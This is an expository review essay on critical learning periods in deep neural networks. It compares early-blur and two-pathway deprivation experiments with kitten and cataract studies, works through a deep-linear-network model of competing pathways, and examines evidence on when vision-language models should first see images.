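The claim that artificial neural networks have critical periods comes from *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* (Achille, Rovere and Soatto, 2017; final version 2019). Achille and colleagues trained networks to sort the small photographs of CIFAR-10 into ten categories, and blurred the photographs early in training to imitate a cataract. They shrank each picture from 32 by 32 pixels to 8 by 8, then enlarged it again by blending between the remaining pixels. The shrunken picture has a sixteenth as many pixels, enough to show where the large light and dark patches are but not the texture of fur or the outline of an ear.

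The main network was convolutional, meaning that each layer slides small filters across its input and passes on a map of where each filter's pattern occurs. It was trained on blurred images for the first *t*₀ epochs and then on the originals for 160 more. The control network skipped the blurred phase (*t*₀ = 0) and was trained on the originals for 160 epochs. Both networks therefore had the same amount of training on sharp images, so a lack of such training cannot explain a worse result in the network that started with blurred ones.

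Networks ended up much less accurate if the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs. Their error on the test pictures was up to three times the control's, so if the control misclassified 6% of the pictures, they could misclassify up to 18%.

Ending the blur later also makes it longer, so this experiment can't separate the effect of age from that of duration, and neither could Hubel and Wiesel's timing study in kittens. To separate them, Achille and colleagues kept the length of the deficit constant, as Olson and Freeman had, and blurred the images for 40 epochs starting at different points in training. The blur did the most harm when it began around epoch 30, in the middle of the phase when accuracy normally climbs fastest. Blur that began after accuracy had levelled off did little or no harm. The timing is only approximate, because a deficit that starts at epoch 30 lasts until epoch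 70.

The problem may lie in the first layer's filters. A network trained on blurred pictures develops only smooth filters there, without the many fine-detail filters that a network trained on sharp pictures develops. If the blur ended too late, the filters stayed smooth even after long training on sharp pictures.

Achille and colleagues write that no amount of further training undoes the damage, but in their main experiment the learning rate shrank by 3% per epoch, which made recovery harder as training went on. They saw a similar pattern with a constant learning rate, though over a longer time scale. However, *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that restarting the learning rate after the deficit almost closes the gap with networks trained without it.

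### Which deficits do lasting harm

Networks recovered quickly from two other deficits, reaching normal accuracy soon after each ended. In one, the network trained on upside-down pictures before the originals. In the other, the experimenters shuffled the category names, so that every frog might be labeled a ship, and later corrected them. Upside-down pictures still contain fine edges and textures, and a network can adjust to new labels by changing its last layer. Achille and colleagues compare this to adults adapting to goggles that invert the scene. The result makes it unlikely that networks simply retain whatever they learn first.

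Training first on white noise did less harm than training first on blurred images, although noise contains no information about the pictures. Achille and colleagues suggest that blur does more harm because the network learns from blurred images, wrongly, that images have no fine structure. They compare training on noise to rearing an animal in the dark, which prolongs the critical period.

Training on noise is only loosely comparable to darkness, because the network still had to memorise thousands of arbitrary pairs of noise patterns and labels. The experimenters could not use blank images, because a network with a constant input soon settles on a trivial answer and then cannot learn from new data. They also argue that noise is more realistic, since the eye's light-sensitive cells keep up some background activity behind closed lids. In kittens, a noisy eye loses more of its influence than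 a silent one, but this experiment had no silent condition for comparison.

Early blur did much more harm when Achille and colleagues added layers while holding the learning rate constant. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) supports this with a much simpler network, in which each layer only multiplies and adds. Stacking such layers does not let the network compute anything that a single layer could not, so depth can matter only by changing how the network learns. Suppose an input *x* passes through two weights, giving an output of *w*₂ · *w*₁ · *x*. The slope of the loss for *w*₁ is then proportional to *w*₂, so how fast the first weight learns depends on the current value of the second, a dependence that a single layer does not have.

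Several other explanations failed, including the idea that the learning signal fades on its way back through the layers before it can correct the early filters. A ResNet, whose shortcuts carry signals past some of the layers, had an even sharper critical period, and the gradients that reached the first layers were no smaller after a deficit. The effect also appeared in a network without sliding filters that learned to read handwritten digits, so it does not require convolution or photographs. Replacing ordinary gradient descent with Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight, gave similar results.

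The critical period was shortest and sharpest without weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Increasing weight decay made the period longer and less sharp, until the network stopped training properly. Achille and colleagues think weight decay slows learning and limits how far the higher layers can compensate for the deficit, which pushes the lower layers to learn new features. Experimenters can therefore alter a network's critical period by changing its depth or weight decay, as they can alter a mouse's with diazepam, although neither setting has an obvious counterpart in the mouse experiments.

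### Fisher information

A cortex can grow and lose connections, but these networks keep the same connections throughout training, and only the importance of each one changes. To measure that importance, Achille and colleagues asked how much the network's output probabilities would change if its weights changed slightly. For a small change *δw*, the difference between the old and new probabilities is proportional to *δw* · *F* · *δw*, where *F* is the Fisher information matrix. A weight with low Fisher information can change, or even disappear, with little effect on the output.

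The full matrix has a row and a column for every weight, so a network with a million weights would need a trillion entries. Achille and colleagues therefore used the trace, the sum of the entries on the diagonal:

tr(*F*) = E over *x* and *y* of ‖∇ log *p*(*y* | *x*)‖²

Here *p*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the network gives to category *y* for picture *x*. To estimate the trace, the computer takes a training picture and, ignoring its true label, draws a category at random according to the network's own probabilities. It calculates how steeply the logarithm of that category's probability changes with each weight (the gradient, ∇), squares these slopes and adds them up. It then averages the result (E) over many pictures and draws.

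In the undamaged network, the trace rose steeply during the first epochs, then fell as test accuracy began to improve more slowly. Achille and colleagues interpret the rise as memorising and the fall as useful forgetting, in which the network discards variation that does not help it classify. They compare this to the visual cortex of macaques, where the number of synapses rises early in life and then declines.

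A temporary blur did the most harm if it began when the undamaged network's Fisher information was high, and less if it began later, as the information fell. This match is striking because the two measurements come from different networks. The Fisher information was measured in a network that never saw blurred images, and the harm was measured at the end of training in networks that saw them at various ages.

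The experimenters also calculated how the information was spread over the layers.

| Early training pictures | Layers that came to hold most of the information |
|---|---|
| Sharp | Middle |
| Blurred until epoch 100 | Top, even after sharp pictures replaced them |
| Blurred for a shorter time | Top at first, then partly back to the middle |
| Upside down | Middle, as in normal training |
| White noise | More in the lower layers than after blur |

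Blur destroys the small and medium-sized features that the middle layers would normally process, so the network relies on the top layers instead. If the blur ends early, the network can still move information back to the middle layers. Achille and colleagues call this capacity "information plasticity" and propose that the critical period ends when the network loses it. Plasticity here refers to how information is distributed over the weights, and it can decline while accuracy keeps rising.

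The correlation shows that the Fisher information of a healthy network indicates when blur will do the most harm, but it is weaker evidence about the cause. Achille and colleagues did not raise or lower the information directly to see whether the critical period moved, whereas researchers did this with inhibition in mice. They also fitted one curve to the other using an exponential function with three adjustable constants, so the curves agree only in shape and timing.

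Part of the fall in Fisher information may just reflect more confident predictions. A simple example is a network with one weight, an input of 1 and two categories, which uses the standard logistic function to give one category a probability of *p*. Its Fisher information is *p* · (1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when *p* is 0.5 and about 0.01 when *p* is 0.99. Real networks also make more confident predictions as they train, so their Fisher information could fall without any loss of the ability to reorganise.

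Networks first trained on blurred images had more Fisher information than normally trained ones, and it stayed high after the blur ended, yet they failed to recover. The total amount of information therefore cannot be what keeps a network flexible. Achille and colleagues attribute the excess to the networks memorising labels one by one. If their account is right, the distribution of information across layers must matter more than the total. The evidence for this is a set of before-and-after profiles from a few kinds of deficit.

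They also offer a geometric interpretation. Fisher information approximates the curvature of the loss landscape, so its rise and fall suggest that training passes through a narrow, steep-sided region and then enters a broad valley. If the images change after that, the network cannot get back. The harm grows smoothly with the length of the deficit, which counts against the alternative explanation that blur drives the network into one particular bad valley. If it did, each network should either fall in or escape.

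Achille and colleagues suggest that brains may lose physical connections because they lose information plasticity, rather than the other way round. The mice that received diazepam in complete darkness are hard to reconcile with this suggestion, because their critical period closed before they had any visual information to distribute.

### A blurred image and a closed eye

The paper's network curves resemble the kitten curves printed beside them, but the two deficits differ. The blur covered the network's whole input, which corresponds to a deficit in both eyes, while the kittens had only one eye closed. Closing one eye does its extra damage mainly because the open eye gains an advantage. The network has only one input, so its impairment must come from something other than competition between the eyes.

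Achille and colleagues explain in an appendix that they wanted to simulate cataracts but found too little animal data to draw a reliable sensitivity curve. They instead used data from the more common one-eye experiments, which they considered similar in trend. This substitution is a reasonable way to illustrate an idea, but it makes the similarity of the curves poor evidence for a shared cause.

The measurements differ as well. One pair of graphs compares a network's accuracy at sorting photographs with the finest stripes a kitten could see. Experimenters measured the kittens' acuity when they reopened the eye, whereas the networks had 160 epochs to recover before the test. The other pair compares network accuracy with the number of cortical cells that had lost their connection to one eye in Olson and Freeman's experiment. There, eye closures of 10 to 12 days correspond to the network's 40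 epochs of blurred images.

An epoch doesn't correspond to a fixed number of days, so the horizontal axes can be stretched until the peaks line up. Achille and colleagues also rescaled the vertical axis of the normal learning curves they drew behind the sensitivity data. For published sensitivity curves, they used the difference between two decaying exponentials, a standard formula with four adjustable constants. With suitable constants, this formula produces a single hump, so it accounts for some of the smooth rise and fall.

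Children born with dense cataracts in both eyes are a closer match for a network whose whole input is blurred. According to *An electrophysiological biomarker for the classification of cataract-reversal patients*, each extra week of deprivation in the first three or four months of life markedly and persistently lowers the acuity these children reach after surgery. Children whose cataracts developed later in childhood do better, and some of their visual abilities come close to normal. This fits the claim that, even without competition between the eyes, an early deficit in the whole input does lasting harm and a later one does less.

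The networks and people seem to differ in which kind of deficit does more harm. Blur did more harm than noise in the networks, but in people the loss of nearly all pattern seems to be worse than blur. *Learning to see after early and extended blindness* describes the amblyopia that follows cataracts in both eyes as the most severe form in its effect on higher-level perception. To match the networks, children whose images are only blurred, by uncorrected long or short sight, would have to fare worse than children with cataracts in both eyes.

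### Infants start with blurred vision

Healthy babies also start with blurred vision, something like the network's deficit. Newborns see at 20 feet roughly what an adult can see at 400 to 600 feet, and their acuity takes months to approach the adult level. Yet they normally grow up to see well, so early blur must be less harmful to children than it was to Achille and colleagues' networks.

Vogelsang, Gilad-Gutnick and colleagues (2018), in *Potential downside of high initial visual acuity*, proposed that newborns' blurred vision is useful. They considered children who had surgery for cataracts present at birth and later struggled to judge how the features of a face are arranged. The usual explanation is that these children missed a critical period for learning about faces, but Vogelsang and colleagues suggested that they lacked the early experience of blurred vision. A child who gains sight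 after surgery starts with much sharper vision than a newborn has, and so may never need to combine information from large areas of the image.

Researchers trained a convolutional network to recognise faces from blurred pictures, sharp pictures, or one kind followed by the other. Starting with blur gave the network's first filters larger receptive fields, meaning that each responded to a pattern spread over more of the image. The National Eye Institute's *NIH-funded study proposes blurry vision in babies may guide brain development* (2018) reports that a fairly short period of blur was enough to enlarge the receptive fields, and that they stayed large after the network moved on to sharp pictures. The network that started with blur also performed best overall when tested on faces at a range of blur levels.

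Achille and colleagues had also found that early blur has a lasting effect on the first filters. They considered this damage because their network lacked filters for fine detail, but Vogelsang and colleagues considered it an advantage because their network kept its filters for coarse patterns. Whether the effect is harmful or helpful depends largely on how the network is tested.

### Sharp tests and blurred tests

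Katzhendler and Weinshall (2019), in *Blurred Images Lead to Bad Local Minima*, repeated the face experiment. They trained one network on blurred faces for 250 epochs and then sharp faces for 250, and another on sharp faces for all 500. The blur-first network did worse on sharp test faces, as Achille and colleagues would have predicted. It did better only when they combined scores over all levels of blur, but the other network had never trained on blurred faces.

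They then trained another network on blurred and sharp faces mixed together from the start. It did better than the blur-first network at every level of blur. Including blurred pictures in the training set therefore helped on blurred tests, but showing them first had no benefit.

Another of their comparisons isolates the effect of the early blur. Two networks trained on the same mixture of blurred and sharp faces for 500 epochs, but one had first trained on blurred faces for 250 epochs. That network did worse, despite the extra training. Its larger receptive fields did not help with new tasks either. When Katzhendler and Weinshall used the networks' filters to recognise unfamiliar faces and indoor scenes, those from the network trained only on sharp faces worked better.

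These results seriously weaken the network's value as evidence about children. People see blur throughout life, because anything well in front of or behind the point they are looking at is out of focus. A model of a child after cataract surgery should therefore be trained on a mix of blurred and sharp images, which is the training that worked best. Early blur may still help children, since a child's brain is not a small convolutional network. Pawan Sinha, the senior researcher on the original study, told the National Eye Institute that such networks should be used cautiously as models of human vision.

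Raj, Prajaapat and colleagues (2025), in *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 with heavy blur for 13 epochs, lighter blur for 27, and mostly sharp pictures for the last 160. They tested the networks on ordinary pictures and on pictures spoiled in 15 ways, including noise, snow and fog. For a network of the same general type as Achille and colleagues', training on blurred pictures first reduced the error on spoiled pictures from 31.2% to 27.8% but raised the error on ordinary pictures from 6.1% to 6.8%.

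Raj and colleagues call the critical-period account incomplete and describe the loss of accuracy on ordinary pictures as marginal. The first point is fair, but whether the loss is marginal depends on the network. Error on ordinary pictures rose in all seven combinations of network and dataset they report. In the worst case, a deep ResNet on larger photographs, it rose from 11.0% to 16.0%, while error on corrupted pictures fell by less than three percentage points. Raj and colleagues accept that early blur reduces accuracy on pictures like those in the training set.

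### How the blur ends

The training schedule explains much of the remaining disagreement. Raj and colleagues kept blurring some pictures throughout training so that the network wouldn't forget how to handle them. The share of pictures blurred at each level was proportional to the number of epochs already spent at that level. In the last 160 epochs, 6.5% of the pictures still had the heavy blur and 13.5% had the lighter one. The table gives the results for one type of network on CIFAR-10.

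| Training | Error on ordinary pictures | Error on spoiled pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp throughout | 5.4% | 24.6% |
| Heavy blur, lighter blur, then mostly sharp | 6.6% | 17.6% |
| One picture in five blurred throughout | 6.2% | 18.0% |
| Heavy blur for 20 epochs, then only sharp | 20.2% | 23.5% |

Blurring one image in five throughout training gave nearly all the benefit of the developmental schedule, and slightly better accuracy on ordinary images. Raj and colleagues take the remaining difference of 0.4 points on corrupted images as evidence that an early deficit is useful in itself. But elsewhere in the paper, the same schedule and type of network give an error of 18.8% instead of 17.6%, so a gap of 0.4 points could easily be due to chance.

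The last row of the table matches Achille and colleagues' experiment much more closely, and it shows the same harm. Twenty epochs of heavy blur followed by 180 epochs of sharp pictures left the network with almost four times the normal error on sharp pictures. Raj and colleagues attribute this to forgetting, but forgetting would explain errors on blurred pictures, not on the sharp ones the network had just been training on. The harm is also larger than in the original experiment, where blur had to last at least 40 epochs to do severe damage, so the result needs to be replicated.

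The harm done by a sudden change varies, and a gradual change does not always help. In *Convolutional neural networks trained with a developmental sequence of blurry to clear images*, Jang and Tong (2021) trained a network on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. They reduced the blur in four steps of ten epochs each, then trained the network on sharp pictures for ten more epochs. It ended up about as accurate at every level of blur as a network trained only on sharp pictures, so the early blur had brought no benefit but done no obvious harm.

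In that network, the filters shifted back towards fine detail as the pictures became sharper, whereas Achille and colleagues' filters did not. Unlike Achille and colleagues, Jang and Tong kept the learning rate constant, removed the blur gradually and used over 20 times as many pictures per epoch. Any of these differences might explain the result. Counting epochs is a poor way to compare the networks' ages, because one pass through ImageNet involves far more learning steps than one pass through CIFAR-10, unless the batches are much larger.

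### Faces, objects and colour

Whether a network keeps its ability to recognise blurred images depends on the task, even when the training schedule is nearly the same. Jang and Tong also trained a network to tell 395 celebrities apart, and it remained good at recognising blurred faces after training moved on to sharp ones. The object network lost the ability almost at once. After training at the heaviest blur, it classified 19.2% of equally blurred objects correctly. After the next stage, with half as much blur, its accuracy on the most heavily blurred objects had dropped to 0.37%, close to the 0.1% expected from guessing.

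Jang and Tong attribute the difference to how much the networks still had to learn. The face network was nearly perfect on its training pictures by the second stage, so it made few errors that could change its weights further, and it kept its coarse filters. The object network was still making many errors, and it overwrote its old filters as each reduction in blur gave it new detail to learn from.

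When Jang and Tong adjusted the object photographs to have the same average mix of coarse and fine detail as the face photographs, the network still lost its ability to handle blur. Extra fine detail in the object photographs therefore does not explain the loss. Networks trained to distinguish dog breeds or bird species also lost this ability, so the fine distinctions that face recognition requires do not explain the difference between faces and objects.

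Yoshihara, Fukiage and Nishida (2023), in *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans*, found much the same with 16 object categories. Training on blurred and then sharp images made their network only slightly better at recognizing blurred images, while mixing the two throughout training made it about as good as people. A later summary, in *Potential role of developmental experience in the emergence of the parvo-magno distinction*, names only face recognition as benefiting from starting with blur, with the qualifier "at least".

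Some object networks are exceptions. In *Early experience with low-pass filtered images facilitates visual category learning* (Jinsi, Henderson and Tarr, 2023), networks that started with blurred pictures and gradually moved to sharp ones became more accurate at naming everyday objects than networks that had only sharp pictures. The benefit carried over when the networks then learned finer categories from ImageNet. But it appeared only with greyscale pictures. With colour, all the networks were about equally accurate, perhaps because colour gave them another way to identify objects and made shape less important. The effect was also less apparent when the learning rate followed a schedule.

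Another limitation of infant vision may be more useful than blur. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) trained networks in a way that imitated the development of acuity, colour vision and contrast sensitivity from birth to age 25. They tested the networks on pictures in which shape and texture conflict, such as an aeroplane with the skin of an elephant. People go by the shape about 96% of the time. An ordinary network did so in 34% of its decisions, and networks with the developmental training did so in 70 to 90%, depending on the settings.

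When Lu and colleagues varied the three parts separately, blur alone raised the figure only from 34% to 41%, while contrast alone raised it to 73%. Their contrast filter removes components of the picture too faint for a child of that age to detect. This takes out a lot of fine texture but spares strong edges, which blur would soften. One version of the full training improved accuracy on sharp pictures from 63.0% to 65.0%, so an early deficit does not always reduce accuracy, though a version that relied more heavily on shape lost 4.3 points.

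The schedule may help explain why the blur did so little harm. In the version whose timing Jinsi and colleagues describe in most detail, each epoch stood for two months of life. They note that children's acuity keeps improving until about age three, which would be epoch 18 of 300. The network was therefore trained on blurred images for only a small part of its training, and the blur faded gradually.

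The face-recognition results led to a suggestion that children might benefit if their sight improved more gradually after cataract surgery. The network experiments support this only weakly, because training on a mix of blurred and sharp faces worked better than starting with blurred ones. Unlike the networks, these children have also already lost months of patterned vision, and further blur would prolong a deficit that is known to lower their acuity.

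## Weakening one of a network's two inputs early in training

In *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks*, Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2022) built networks with two inputs and weakened only one, because a network whose only input is blurred has no equivalent of a deprived kitten's open eye.

The researchers cut each CIFAR-10 photograph down the middle and gave the left half to one pathway and the right half to another. Each pathway consisted of the early layers of a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network. The network added the two pathways' outputs and passed the sum through its remaining layers.

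To imitate a weak eye, they first trained the network with the right half of each picture blurred as heavily as Achille and colleagues had blurred whole pictures. They then trained it for another 180 epochs with both halves sharp. Across the dataset, the right halves are about as useful as the left for recognising the object, so a lasting preference for the left half should come from the early blur.

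### Relative source variance

Accuracy is a poor guide to whether the network still uses the right half, because the left half often shows enough of the object to identify it. Kleinman and colleagues wanted a measure for the network's units that resembled ocular dominance. They held the left half fixed at one example, showed the network many different right halves, and recorded how much each unit's output varied. Then they held the right half fixed and varied the left. The relative source variance (RSV) compares the two results:

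RSV = (*V*ᵣ − *V*ₗ) / (*V*ᵣ + *V*ₗ)

Here *V*ᵣ is the variance of the unit's output when only the right half changes, and *V*ₗ is the variance when only the left half changes. The RSV is 1 for a unit that depends only on the right half, −1 for one that depends only on the left, and 0 for one that varies equally with both. If a unit's variance is 1 for the right half and 9 for the left, its RSV is (1 − 9) / (1 + 9), or −0.8. The experimenters repeated the measurement for many fixed examples and plotted the RSVs of all the units in the last layer before classification.

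The formula has the same form as the continuous index of ocular dominance, but it uses variances, which exaggerate differences. If a unit just adds its two inputs, giving the left half three times the weight of the right, the variances are in a ratio of 9 to 1, so the RSV is −0.8, while an index based on the responses themselves would be −0.5. A score of 0 also doesn't show that a unit does more than add the two halves, since a unit that adds them with equal weights also scores 0.

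### What early blur did

After normal training, the scores clustered around 0. After a long enough period of early blur, they clustered around −1 and stayed there despite 180 epochs of sharp pictures. Nearly all the units depended on the left half alone, much as most cells in a deprived kitten respond only to the open eye. Longer periods of blur also reduced the network's accuracy, but by much less than one might expect from the change in the units.

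Another version of the experiment supports the RSV result. Kleinman and colleagues occasionally masked one pathway during training, so that the network also learned to classify pictures from a single half. They could then measure how much information about the category the network extracted from each half. After a long deficit, it extracted little from the right half, even though that half was sharp again.

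The learning rate in the main experiment shrank by 3% per epoch, which could have prevented recovery. A constant rate gave similar results, so the decline is not the whole explanation. But the constant rate was 0.0005, which may be too low for the network to recover at any age. The main experiment started at 0.075 and reached 0.0005 only after about 165 epochs. In a separate test with a simpler type of network, also at a constant rate, the early blur did more lasting harm when the pathways had more layers.

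The left half of a photograph may show a frog's head and the right half its legs, whereas a kitten's eyes see largely the same things from slightly different positions. Blurring one half therefore removes details that the other half doesn't contain. Animals also match points between the two eyes' images to judge depth, but matching points between the two halves of a photograph would not help the network.

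### Halves that do not belong together

Early in training in a second experiment, both halves were sharp but came from different pictures. The correct answer was the left picture's category half the time and the right picture's category the rest of the time. Kleinman and colleagues compared this to a squint.

After a long mismatch, the units split into two groups, with scores near 1 and −1, and few depended on both halves. Cortical cells in monkeys with a squint show a similar split. Accuracy also fell, but less than after blur, apparently because the network could still use each half separately.

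The experiment's design may have encouraged the split. During the mismatch, the network had separate outputs for the left and right pictures, and the experimenters corrected whichever output the label applied to. This rewarded the network for keeping the two halves' information apart, a training signal that a monkey with a squint does not receive.

Neither experiment required the network to combine its inputs, so the team next used a task that requires both inputs. They gave the network two frames from each clip in Kinetics, a collection of videos showing 400 kinds of human action. Together, the frames contain information about movement that neither contains alone. The network was a transformer, a type of network that divides images into patches and learns which patches to relate to one another.

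For 20 of the 120 training epochs, the two frames came from unrelated clips. The experimenters varied when this period began but not how long it lasted, so every network had 100 epochs of matched frames. A mismatch during the sensitive part of training lowered final accuracy by up to 20%. This is better evidence of lasting harm to function than the split-image results, because the network could not make up for the loss by using only one frame.

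The harm largely disappeared when the network first learned to reconstruct images. Kleinman and colleagues hid 75% of the image patches and trained the network to fill them in from the visible patches of both frames. They then trained it for 20 epochs to name the actions. A period of mismatched frames during reconstruction had little effect on final accuracy, no matter when the mismatch began.

They suggest that inputs normally compete to supply the answer, and that reconstruction reduces this competition because the network has to represent both frames. This is plausible, but the two training methods differed in other ways. Reconstruction lasted 800 epochs, 200 of them with mismatched frames, which left 600 epochs with matched frames, compared with 100 in the labelled task. Mismatched frames also interfere less with reconstruction, since the network can still fill in each frame's missing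 patches from its visible parts, whereas in the labelled task one of the two frames had nothing to do with the answer.

The reconstruction network also makes RSV harder to use as a sign of damage. Even when its frames had matched throughout, its units fell into two groups that favoured different frames, and they became only slightly more balanced after the final training on actions. A network that has never had a deficit can therefore have units that each favour one input.

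### A race between two pathways

*Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* describes this competition with equations. In its model, two pathways receive the same complete input, each pathway only multiplies and adds, and the network sums their outputs. The task breaks down into independent features, each with a target strength *S* that the pathways' combined strength must reach.

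For one feature, let *u*₁ be the strength of the good pathway and *u*₂ the strength of the deprived one. Suppose a pathway has *D* layers, and that its weights for this feature all have the same value *w*. This is what "balanced" weights means here. The pathway multiplies the feature by each weight in turn, so its strength is *u* = *w*^*D*. The loss is half the squared error, ½(*S* − *u*₁ − *u*₂)². Gradient descent with small steps changes each weight in proportion to the error and to the product of the pathway's other weights:

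d*w*/d*t* = *w*^(*D* − 1) · (*S* − *u*₁ − *u*₂)

A small change in all *D* weights changes the strength by *D* · *w*^(*D* − 1) times as much. Multiplying the two expressions gives *D* · *w*^(2*D* − 2) times the error, and since *w* = *u*^(1/*D*), this becomes

d*u*/d*t* = *D* · *u*^(2 − 2/*D*) · (*S* − *u*₁ − *u*₂)

This equation applies to each pathway, with *u* as that pathway's strength and the same error for both. With one layer, the exponent is zero, so a pathway's growth does not depend on its strength. With more layers, a stronger pathway grows faster.

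Suppose that when a deficit ends, the good pathway has reached a strength of 1 and the deprived one is still at 0.01. With four layers, the exponent is 1.5, so the good pathway at first grows 1,000 times as fast. Both stop growing when their strengths add up to the target of 10.

There is a short way to find where they stop. Dividing one pathway's equation by the other's removes the error, which leaves a fixed relation between the two strengths:

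d*u*₁ / *u*₁^(2 − 2/*D*) = d*u*₂ / *u*₂^(2 − 2/*D*)

Integrating both sides gives a quantity that stays constant for the rest of training. Its form depends on the depth.

| Layers in each pathway | Quantity that stays constant | Its value in the example | Good pathway at the end | Deprived pathway at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *u*₁ − *u*₂ | 0.99 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | *u*₁ / *u*₂ | 100 | 9.9 | 0.1 |
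| 4 | 1/√*u*₂ − 1/√*u*₁ | 9 | 9.99 | 0.012 |

With one layer, the pathways grow by equal amounts, so the good pathway's initial lead of 0.99 hardly matters by the end. With two layers, they grow by equal factors, so the good pathway remains 100 times as strong. With four layers, 1/√*u*₂ never falls below 9, so the deprived pathway's strength cannot exceed 1/81 (about 0.0123), however large the target is.

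The imbalance lasts because any two strengths that add up to 10 give zero error, so once the total is right, nothing pushes the network towards a more equal split. Kleinman and colleagues earlier analysed a linear network with a single pathway, where disabling one input early held back learning about another. That network eventually recovered, because only one set of overall input strengths minimised its loss.

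### Early and late deficits in the model

The experimenters checked the theory by training two four-layer pathways on a small artificial task with a constant learning rate. They blocked learning in one pathway for 150 epochs, starting at epoch 0, 400 or 750. When the block started at epoch 0, the other pathway learned every feature. When it started at epoch 400, the other pathway took over only the features that neither had yet learned. Starting at epoch 750 had a negligible effect. The pathways learn strong features first, so each feature has its own critical period, which ends when they have learned it. Networks with ordinary non-linear units behaved similarly.

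They also simulated Ray Guillery's experiment, in which he closed one of a kitten's eyes and destroyed a small patch of retina in the other. They blocked learning in one pathway for the first 200 epochs and permanently removed one feature from the other. The blocked pathway later learned only that feature.

This happens because, with *u*₁ held at zero for that feature, the error in the equation remains until the deprived pathway supplies the whole target. But the features in this model do not interact, so the result follows almost directly from how the model is built. The result shows that competition is enough to produce Guillery's pattern, though other mechanisms might produce it too.

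The deficit in the model freezes the deprived pathway's weights but still counts that pathway's output towards the total. The weights don't weaken during the deficit; they only fall behind those of the other pathway, which keeps learning. Closing a kitten's eyelid has a different effect, because noisy activity from the closed eye actively weakens its connections. Silencing the eye with tetrodotoxin would be a closer match to the model.

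Late deficits are also harmless partly because the frozen pathway's output still counts toward the total. Suppose both two-layer pathways have reached a strength of 5, so the error is zero and freezing one of them changes nothing. If the deficit removed that pathway's output as well, the other pathway would grow to 10 to compensate. When the output returned, the total would be 15, and both pathways would shrink in proportion, to about 6.7 and 3.3. Such a late deficit would therefore leave a lasting imbalance, though a much smaller one than an early deficit would.

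The network in these simulations learned the same overall response to its input regardless of the deficit's timing. The deficit changed which pathway produced that response, so this model cannot explain a loss of accuracy.

### Filling in a table from a few entries

The same paper studied accuracy using matrix completion, the problem of filling in a table's missing entries from the known ones, such as predicting how people would rate films they have not seen. The problem is solvable if the table has low rank, meaning that every row is a mixture of a few basic rows.

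The experimenters first trained a linear network on some of the entries of a 100-by-100 matrix of rank 10, then trained it for another 30,000 epochs on the same positions in a rank-5 matrix of the same size. The network's estimate of the matrix was the product of its layers' weights, and the experimenters tested how well it predicted the entries left out of training.

With three layers and 2,000 known entries, long training on the first table made the network worse at completing the second. The harm was smaller with two layers. A single-layer network showed no effect, but only because it cannot predict unseen entries. Training changes only its values for the known entries.

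The order of the tasks also mattered. Starting with a table of rank 2 or 5 did not impair learning of the final rank-5 table. A deep linear network that starts with small weights tends to find a low-rank solution, adding basic patterns one at a time. If it has already learned ten patterns from the first table, it can adjust them to fit the known entries of the second without discarding the extra ones, which makes its predictions for the other entries less accurate.

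With 3,000 or 4,000 known entries, the network found the correct table even after long training on the first task, because there were enough entries to rule out the solutions with surplus patterns. A critical period in this model therefore results from limited data as well as from depth and early experience. This may help explain why early blur did no obvious harm in Jang and Tong's experiment, which used far more pictures than CIFAR-10 contains.

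### Should models learn images and text together?

Engineers often build multimodal models, which handle several kinds of data, by training a language model on text and an image network on pictures before joining them. Based on their results, Kleinman and colleagues warned that models built this way may fail to learn what only the combination of inputs can reveal, and advised training on all the inputs together from the start.

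In *Should VLMs be Pre-trained with Image Data?*, Keh, Mercat and colleagues (2025) found what looks like the opposite in vision-language models (VLMs), which take in images and text and produce text. They took copies of a language model with 1.4 billion weights at several stages of its text training and trained each one on a mixture of text and captioned images. Models that had completed 80% of their text training did best on both image and text tasks, while those given images from the very beginning did poorly.

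However, this experiment varied the total amount of training as well as the timing. Every model received 28 billion tokens (small pieces of text or images) of mixed training. The model that started from scratch had no other training, while the one at the 80% stage had already processed 3.44 trillion tokens of text. Waiting until text training was complete lowered the average score by about 2%. This might mean that a critical period had ended, but these models also needed their learning rate raised again, which Keh and colleagues acknowledge could explain the difference.

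In *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), researchers at Meta and Oxford trained each model on a trillion tokens in total and varied how much text came before the first images. The later the images began, the worse the models did at most visual tasks. However, a later start also meant less image data. A model trained on images from the start saw 500 billion image tokens, while one first trained on 800 billion tokens of text saw only 100 billion.

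A larger experiment in the same paper was meant to correct for this. Two models with 13.5 billion weights were trained on the same amount of image data, but one received it only in the last 40% of training. The model given images from the start averaged 41.42 on visual understanding and 52.86 on language, compared with 40.66 and 51.78 for the other. The model given images late was better at reading text and charts in images. These are small differences between single training runs. It is also unclear how the images fit into the last 40% of training, because they made up one trillion of the two trillion tokens and 40% of the total is only 800 billion.

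In *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026) varied the order of text and captioned images in training while keeping the amount of each the same. The table gives results for three of these orders. Lower loss is better, and the last column is the score on GQA, a test of questions about pictures.

| Weights | Order of training | Caption loss | Text loss | GQA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
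| 300 million | Text and captions mixed throughout | 1.15 | 3.41 | 41.0% |
| 300 million | Text, then a mixture with 78% captions | 1.05 | 3.53 | 39.7% |
| 300 million | Text, then only captions | 0.99 | 6.31 | 38.7% |
| 1 billion | Text and captions mixed throughout | 0.97 | 3.03 | 41.3% |
| 1 billion | Text, then a mixture with 78% captions | 0.90 | 3.16 | 41.6% |
| 1 billion | Text, then only captions | 0.87 | 5.85 | 42.1% |

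Delaying the images made the models better at predicting captions, which would be surprising if they had missed a critical period for using images. A simpler explanation is that each model did best on the kind of data that dominated the end of its training. The advantage did not reliably extend to answering questions about pictures, and it shrank in the larger model. Liew and colleagues still recommend mixing the data from the start, mainly because delaying the images harms language performance without reliably improving visual performance.

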